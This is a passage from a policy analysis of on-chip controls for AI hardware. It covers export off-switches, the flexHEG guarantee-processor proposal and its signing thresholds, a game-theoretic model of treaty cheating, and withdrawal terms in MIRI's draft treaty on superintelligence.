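Encryption buyers in 1994 were close to the top row, and TSMC was in the bottom row. Chinese companies choosing between an H200 and a Chinese chip are in between. A lower price can make up for some of the risk. If a buyer with a somewhat worse alternative thought a shutdown was 15% likely, the seller would have to cut the price by more than $5,000.

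A government may refuse a risk that its companies would accept. At a 5% risk of shutdown, the expected loss in the example is $5,000 a chip, so a company that gains $10,000 by choosing the American chip will buy it. But the controller could shut down every such chip in the country on the same day, perhaps during a war. If that raised the country's loss to $250,000 a chip, the expected loss would be $12,500, and the government would block the purchase. This could explain the pile of chips in Hong Kong, but so could government support for domestic chipmakers.

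The probability h depends on who holds the keys. If the American government alone held them, a Chinese buyer would expect it to use them in a crisis, or as a threat in a trade dispute. Leaving the keys with Nvidia would help little, because Nvidia has to obey American law. A buyer in an allied country might consider a shutdown much less likely. Sharing the keys between governments would lower h.

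The control's effect on sales also depends on what the seller's government would do without it. Buyers in most allied countries can already get Nvidia's best chips, so an off-switch would add a risk and give them nothing in return. The opponents are right that the control would lose some of these sales wherever rivals were good enough. Where sales would otherwise be banned, the control can only add sales, provided the buyer's own government agrees.

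Offering Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China under a licence condition would be a useful test. Washington bans their sale to China, and in October sellers there were offering servers containing them for more than 20 million yuan, over three times the price of an H200 server. Chinese companies might accept the condition to get the chips legally. No one has publicly reported such an offer from Washington, so it is unknown whether Beijing would let companies accept it.

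A chipmaker that builds a control into every chip could lose more sales in open markets than it gains in restricted ones. If the control let Nvidia sell 500,000 more chips to China but also applied to 4 million chips for other customers, losing more than 12.5% of those other sales would outweigh the gain. Nvidia could avoid this problem with a firmware licence activated only on chips for restricted buyers, but customers elsewhere might still worry that Nvidia could activate it on theirs.

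Alternatives also take time to develop. Kellerman reports that the European Union committed €43 billion to raising its share of world chip manufacturing from 10% to 20% by 2030, but was on course for only 11.7%. China already has its own AI chips and a government willing to direct companies towards them. If better Chinese chips raised the net benefit of the alternative in the example from $20,000 to $25,000, the highest shutdown risk a buyer would accept would fall from 10% to 5%.

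## International agreements and the power to leave them

Buyers have less reason to fear an off-switch if no single government can use it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) applies that idea to treaties. It proposes pairing each AI chip with a second processor whose rules several governments would have to approve. The system, called flexHEG, could prove what a chip has done or limit what it can do.

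FlexHEG is still a proposal. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a proof of concept that was then being built from off-the-shelf parts. Each unit was to cost less than $5,000, mostly for the AI processor, and the design was not meant to meet all the security requirements.

### A second processor on the data path

All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the second processor, which its designers call a guarantee processor, so it can record, encrypt or block the traffic. It shares a tamper-responsive enclosure with the AI chip and the chip's memory. Unlike a network tap outside the rack, which cannot read encrypted traffic, the guarantee processor can check data before encrypting it.

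Petrie and Aarne call this arrangement an interlock. Its main advantage is that nobody has to trust the inner workings of the AI chip, only those of the guarantee processor, which can be a simpler chip with a published design. Other companies might be able to build an interlock without the chipmaker's help, for example by modifying the network card.

The guarantee processor would sign a receipt for each piece of work. Software could then combine thousands of receipts into one statement, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact amount. The processor could also certify that a chip was idle, which would help with the gaps in today's attestation records. In a 30-day month, 1,000 chips have a total of 720,000 hours available. If an operator has receipts for 650,000 hours of permitted work and 70,000 idle hours, there is no time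 left for a secret training run. If the receipts cover only 690,000 hours, the operator has to explain the other 30,000.

Receipts cannot show why someone ran a program. A search for software flaws looks the same whether the user wants to repair or exploit them. A developer could also get around a size limit by training several smaller models and combining them into one system. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to perform worse than a single large model, so they would allow for this by setting the limit lower.

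Rival states would also have to trust the guarantee processor's design. Publishing the code helps, but it doesn't rule out a subtle weakness planted on purpose. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency did this to two American encryption standards. They suggest each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification. Every AI chip would have both, and would lock if their outputs differed. In their example, duplication raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which is twice what Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept under regulation.

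Alternatively, each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, since each would want them to be hard to open. Swapping guarantee processors in the same way would be dangerous, because the bloc that built them could hide a flaw that let it shut down its rival's chips.

### Who can change the rules and who can stop the chips

Each guarantee processor would leave the factory with the public keys of a set of approvers, probably major states or groups of states. It would accept new rules only if enough of the approvers had signed them. Each version of the rules would expire, perhaps after three months. If neither a new version nor an extension arrived in time, the chip would stop.

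In Aarne and Petrie's basic version, all the approvers must sign new rules, but a smaller number, such as a majority, can extend the existing ones. Suppose there are n approvers, and that new rules need k signatures and an extension needs e.

- Any k approvers can change the rules.
- Any n − k + 1 can block a change, because fewer than k are left to sign it.
- To stop the chips by refusing to sign, a group has to block both new rules and extensions. That takes n − m + 1 approvers, where m is the smaller of k and e.

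With five approvers, the possibilities include:

| Signatures for new rules (k) | Signatures for an extension (e) | Can change the rules | Can block a change | Can stop every chip by refusing to sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | All five | Any one | Only all five |
| 5 | 3 | All five | Any one | Any three |
| 5 | 5 | All five | Any one | Any one |
| 4 | 3 | Any four | Any two | Any three |
| 3 | 3 | Any three | Any three | Any three |

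The fourth row has five states, called A, B, C, D and E here. A, B, C and D can pass a rule over E's objection, but D and E together can block one. C, D and E can stop every chip in the system, including their own, so carrying out that threat would hurt them too unless they have secretly found a way round the controls.

A group large enough to change the rules could also aim a new rule at one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that country uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to insist on a veto. They say a state needs n − k votes to block a change, but it needs n − k + 1. With five votes (n) and a threshold of four (k), a state with one vote cannot stop the other four.

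If an extension needs e signatures, any e states can keep the old rules in force. They could publicly approve stricter rules and then secretly extend the old version for some of their own data centres. Raising e makes this harder, but it also lets fewer states threaten to stop everyone's chips. As long as e is no larger than k, the number of states needed to cheat in this way and the number needed to stop every chip add up to n + 1. With five approvers, the two numbers could be one and five, or three and three, but they could not both be five.

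Attestation would help, because each chip could report which version of the rules it was running. But a government might hide some chips in a secret data centre and claim they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside its own guarantee processor, which would number every signature and prevent two conflicting ones. They leave the details to further research.

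### Verification or binding rules

States could use flexHEG only for verification. The guarantee processors would produce evidence that each state was following the agreed limits, without enforcing those limits. A state that wanted to leave could stop supplying evidence and use its chips for anything that same day. The other states would notice and could drop the limits on their own chips just as quickly.

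Under a binding ruleset, the chips would enforce the limits. A government could announce its withdrawal, but its chips would keep following the old rules because it could not sign new ones alone. If one signature were enough to extend the old rules, the government could keep its chips running under them. If an extension needed a majority, the other states could stop those chips by letting the rules expire, but their own chips would stop too unless they signed a new version that treated the withdrawing state's chips differently.

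The departing state could still make chips without guarantee processors, if it had the factories. Aarne and Petrie describe this as a gradual exit that gives other states time to react. How much time they would have depends on how many chips the state needs. If it had a million controlled chips and could make 200,000 uncontrolled ones a year, replacing the whole stock would take five years. But it could make 16,000, the number Meta used for Llama 3, in 29 days. Other states would have more warning if they could monitor the factories, or if the supply chain ran through several countries so that no bloc could make advanced chips alone.

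A state without chip factories could not leave this way. It would have to defeat the controls or buy uncontrolled chips abroad, so a binding ruleset would restrain it more than the states that supply its chips.

Petrie and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each owner voluntarily commits its chips to a set of rules for a fixed time. The owner cannot cancel the commitment, and the chips can prove to others that it exists. Two states could take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that neither had to take the whole risk first. They would renew well before expiry. If each commitment lasted two years and both sides renewed after one, a state that had decided to leave would reveal this by not renewing, and its chips would stay under the rules for another year.

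### Why the weaker agreement may last longer

Aarne and Petrie think a verification agreement would probably be more stable than a binding ruleset, even though the ruleset seems harder to abandon. Their main reason is what would happen if one state secretly found a flaw in the guarantee processor.

Under verification, a state that cheats gains an advantage only until the other states detect it, because they can then immediately use their own chips without limits. Under a binding ruleset, the other states' chips still follow the rules even after the cheating is detected. If new rules need every approver's signature, the cheating state can refuse to sign a version that would release the others. Their engineers would then have to find a flaw of their own to exploit while the cheating state extended its lead.

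A lower threshold would help if there were enough approvers. With five states and a threshold of four, the four honest states could vote to release their chips if the fifth cheated. This does not work with two rival blocs, because a cheating bloc can refuse to sign if both signatures are required, and either bloc can rewrite the rules alone if one signature is enough. The problem is therefore worst in an agreement between only the United States and China.

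The lead a cheating state gains also depends on the kind of flaw it exploits. If it has to open and alter each chip by hand, it frees its chips slowly, and other states may notice before it has freed many. A firmware flaw could free all of them within days. A high c in the cost formula therefore protects the honest states as well as the controller.

Aarne and Petrie describe one situation in which binding rules would be safer. If a state could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for a few hours, evidence of the violation would reach other states too late for them to respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find this plausible in 2025. A verification agreement could also collapse more abruptly, because every chip in the world would become available for forbidden work at once.

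Binding rules have another advantage for a state that is strong now but falling behind in AI. Such a state might otherwise be tempted to use its military power while it is still stronger. If others will still need its cryptographic signature in ten years, it keeps a say over the technology, whereas a verification agreement lasts only as long as the leading state wants to stay in it.

### When would cheating pay?

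Aarne and Petrie test their argument with a simple model of two rival states. Each state can keep to the agreement or secretly break it. Once one state discovers that the other has broken it, the agreement ends and both race to develop AI.

The model sets the value of the status quo under the agreement at 1. Winning the race is worth W. Defeat and catastrophe are both worth nothing. If the race has a probability d of ending in catastrophe, and the state that cheats first has a probability p of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating has an expected value of

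W × p × (1 − d)

The agreement holds if this is less than 1, or in other words if

d > 1 − 1/(W × p)

Suppose winning is worth 1.5 times the status quo, and the first to cheat has a 75% chance of winning. The break-even risk of catastrophe is

1 − 1/(1.5 × 0.75) = 11.1%

Aarne and Petrie's main text gives 10% for the same case. The difference comes from rounding. In the appendix, they start with a 10% risk of catastrophe and calculate that the agreement holds if the chance of winning is below 1/(1.5 × 0.9), or 74%. The main text rounds this up to 75%. At exactly 75% and 10%, cheating is worth 1.0125, very slightly more than the value of 1 for complying.

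The result depends heavily on how much advantage the first party to cheat gains. The table shows how high the risk of catastrophe must be before cheating is no longer worthwhile.

| Chance that the first to cheat wins (p) | Winning worth 1.5 times the status quo | Winning worth 2 times | Winning worth 5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 60% | 0% | 17% | 67% |
| 75% | 11% | 33% | 73% |
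| 90% | 26% | 44% | 78% |
| 100% | 33% | 50% | 80% |

If fast detection kept a cheating state's chance of winning the race down to 60%, an agreement between states with modest ambitions would hold even if a race carried no risk of catastrophe. If a hidden flaw raised that chance to 90%, the agreement would hold only if both states believed that a race was at least 26% likely to end in catastrophe. These results support verification, although the model doesn't show how much a cheating state's chance of winning would fall with faster detection.

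The value a state places on winning matters even more. Aarne and Petrie chose 1.5 as a compromise. They reason that a state that mostly wants to keep what it has would put the value near 1, while a state that values extra territory and resources in proportion to their size would put it between 2 and 10. At a value of 5, the agreement fails in every row unless both sides think catastrophe is more likely than not.

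The paper's appendix contains an error that understates this danger. It gives 1/W as the risk of catastrophe above which cooperation is stable, whatever the cheat's advantage. The paper's own inequality gives 1 − 1/W, as in the bottom row of the table. The two formulas agree when W is 2, but when W is 5 the appendix puts the threshold at a 20% risk of catastrophe instead of 80%.

The assumption that defeat is as bad as catastrophe also makes agreements look more stable than they are. Most governments would rather lose to a rival than see their country destroyed. If defeat were worth 0.4 instead of nothing, the value of cheating in the 11% example would rise, and the break-even risk would become

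1 − 1/(1.5 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 18.4%

Because nobody can measure the risk of catastrophe directly, Aarne and Petrie base their 10% figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median answer was at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without international cooperation, and that the survey probably left out lesser disasters such as a war between great powers. But the model depends on what governments believe, and a government that put the risk at 2% would often find cheating worthwhile.

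Oddly, the model makes an agreement look more stable if its collapse would be more dangerous. Verification leaves every chip available for a sudden race, which may raise that danger, d, and so discourage cheating. But if a government misjudged the risk and cheated anyway, the agreement's collapse would be more dangerous for the same reason.

### Getting the leader to join

The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to sign. The leader in AI might have an 80% chance of winning without an agreement. With W at 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.08 to the leader, so it would stay out of an agreement worth 1.

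The other state could change the leader's mind by offering concessions. It would have only a 20% chance of winning a race, so a race is worth 0.27 to it. It could give up quite a lot and still prefer the agreement, while the leader needs only slightly more than 0.08 in return. Aarne and Petrie mention concessions in general terms. Trade or market access might be enough, if the leader trusted the other state to keep its side of the bargain.

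Real states also have options between full compliance and full defection. One might refuse a single inspection, or fund research into breaking the guarantee processor without using the results. If the others treated each incident as full defection, the agreement could collapse over a misunderstanding. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an offender could win back trust by accepting more intrusive inspections for a time. But if the other states discovered one secret data centre, they would still wonder how many more there were.

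### Safeguards for the governed party

A state that accepts binding rules needs some protection against the other approvers. A veto over new rules lets the state block restrictions aimed at its own industry. Aarne and Petrie also discuss a much stronger mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI computing by withholding operating licences.

They don't expect states to use this power regularly. It is meant to give the weaker side leverage to persuade the leader to slow down or share its technology. If the leader had a million chips and its rival had 200,000, the leader would lose the use of five times as many chips in a mutual shutdown. It therefore has good reason to refuse the deal unless it fears the race itself. A veto that covered only new kinds of large training run would be easier to accept, but engineers would have to find a way for the chips to detect such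 a run.

Letting any one of several states issue licences protects chip owners from a single hostile government. If four governments could each license a chip, and each independently had a 10% chance of refusing a particular customer, the chance of all four refusing would be 1 in 10,000. Allied governments often act together, so the real protection would be weaker.

This safeguard has a serious gap because a state that is one of the licensors can always license its own chips. The licence therefore restrains that state's companies but not its government, which could leave the agreement without any interruption to its computing. To hold licensors to the agreement, each licence would need signatures from at least two rival blocs, which brings back the danger of a hostile shutdown.

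The designers' last safeguard is a baseline ruleset, which they compare to a bill of rights. It sets a minimum of computing that the chip would always allow, even after its licence or rules expired. It could permit any work on a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside world, as well as programs that the authorities had signed as safe, such as a tested model answering questions.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would allow up to 16 H100s without monitoring. Scher and colleagues calculate that these would need two years for a training run of 10²⁴ operations, the size above which the draft bans training altogether. But 16 H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for a model with about a trillion parameters at one byte each. A state that had lost its licences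 but kept a baseline of this size could still run fairly large models for its hospitals and businesses, though it could not easily train new ones.

The baseline would be very difficult to correct later, because it is designed to survive whatever the approvers do. This is a problem if AI research continues. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, after four years it would be 81 times smaller, and work that once took 16 chips two years would take them nine days. A baseline that was harmless when the factory installed it might then be dangerous, and nobody could withdraw it.

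Aarne and Petrie consider a rule that lets restrictions be loosened but never tightened. Owners could choose which updates to install and would ignore any that added restrictions. This would protect owners from later abuse, but the approvers could not force anyone to fix a security flaw. The first version would also have to be very strict, since the approvers could not tighten it if new dangers appeared.

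### Withdrawal under MIRI's draft

Scher and colleagues wrote their draft to stop the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, until researchers know how to build it safely. They rely mainly on physical control. States would gather every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into monitored facilities with inspectors on site. Scher and colleagues also allow for on-chip controls, including remote deactivation, but they estimated in 2025 that secure versions were two to five years away.

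Under the draft, a party could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had put its supreme interests at risk. It would have to give 12 months' notice, a period modeled on the one-year notice in the Outer Space Treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires only 90 days.

During those 12 months, the departing state would have to hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, or make them permanently unusable. The other parties would check that it could no longer build dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues say these terms go beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

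A government that wanted to leave to build more powerful AI would have little reason to comply. It could expel the inspectors, as North Korea did, and its chips would still work. At the efficiency the authors assume for 16 H100s, a facility with 100,000 H100s would pass the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. It could match the training of DeepSeek-R1, a leading Chinese model of early 2025, in about 11 hours. Real clusters lose time to faults and communication, but the other parties would still have days rather than months to respond.

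Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. They considered dismantling the world's AI chips and the factories that make them, after which a departing state might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI. To stop states from stockpiling before they leave, the draft would allow limits on yearly chip production and require special approval for sales of chipmaking equipment.

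The governing council could also struggle to act against its own members. It would start with only the United States and China, and both would have to agree to its decisions. Either could therefore block a surprise inspection on its own territory, although inspectors at the declared facilities would not need a new vote. The withdrawal article has no separate procedure for council members, so if China or the United States left, it could help decide who took charge of its own chips. The draft partly compensates for this by encouraging both countries to gather their own intelligence.

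The draft's main deterrent is force. It would authorise "Protective Actions" against any state that tried to develop superintelligence, including one that had already withdrawn. Except in emergencies, states would first have to try milder measures such as sanctions. Protective Actions could include sabotage by cyberattack, seizure of chips or air strikes on data centres. Members would promise not to treat measured attacks as aggression, but the promise would no longer bind a state that had left. The threat is more believable against a small country than against a nuclear power, because attacking a nuclear power's data centre could start the war that the treaty was partly meant to prevent.

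Scher and colleagues mention three stronger barriers to withdrawal but leave them out of the draft. First, countries could keep important AI infrastructure on neutral territory, as Harack and colleagues also suggest. Second, the United States and China could install switches in each other's clusters, though a departing state could try to block the signal. Third, all new chips could require continuing approval from several parties. If that approval were a licence signed by both the United States and China, either country could stop the other's chips after a withdrawal by refusing to sign, without an air strike, but both governments would first have to accept this arrangement.
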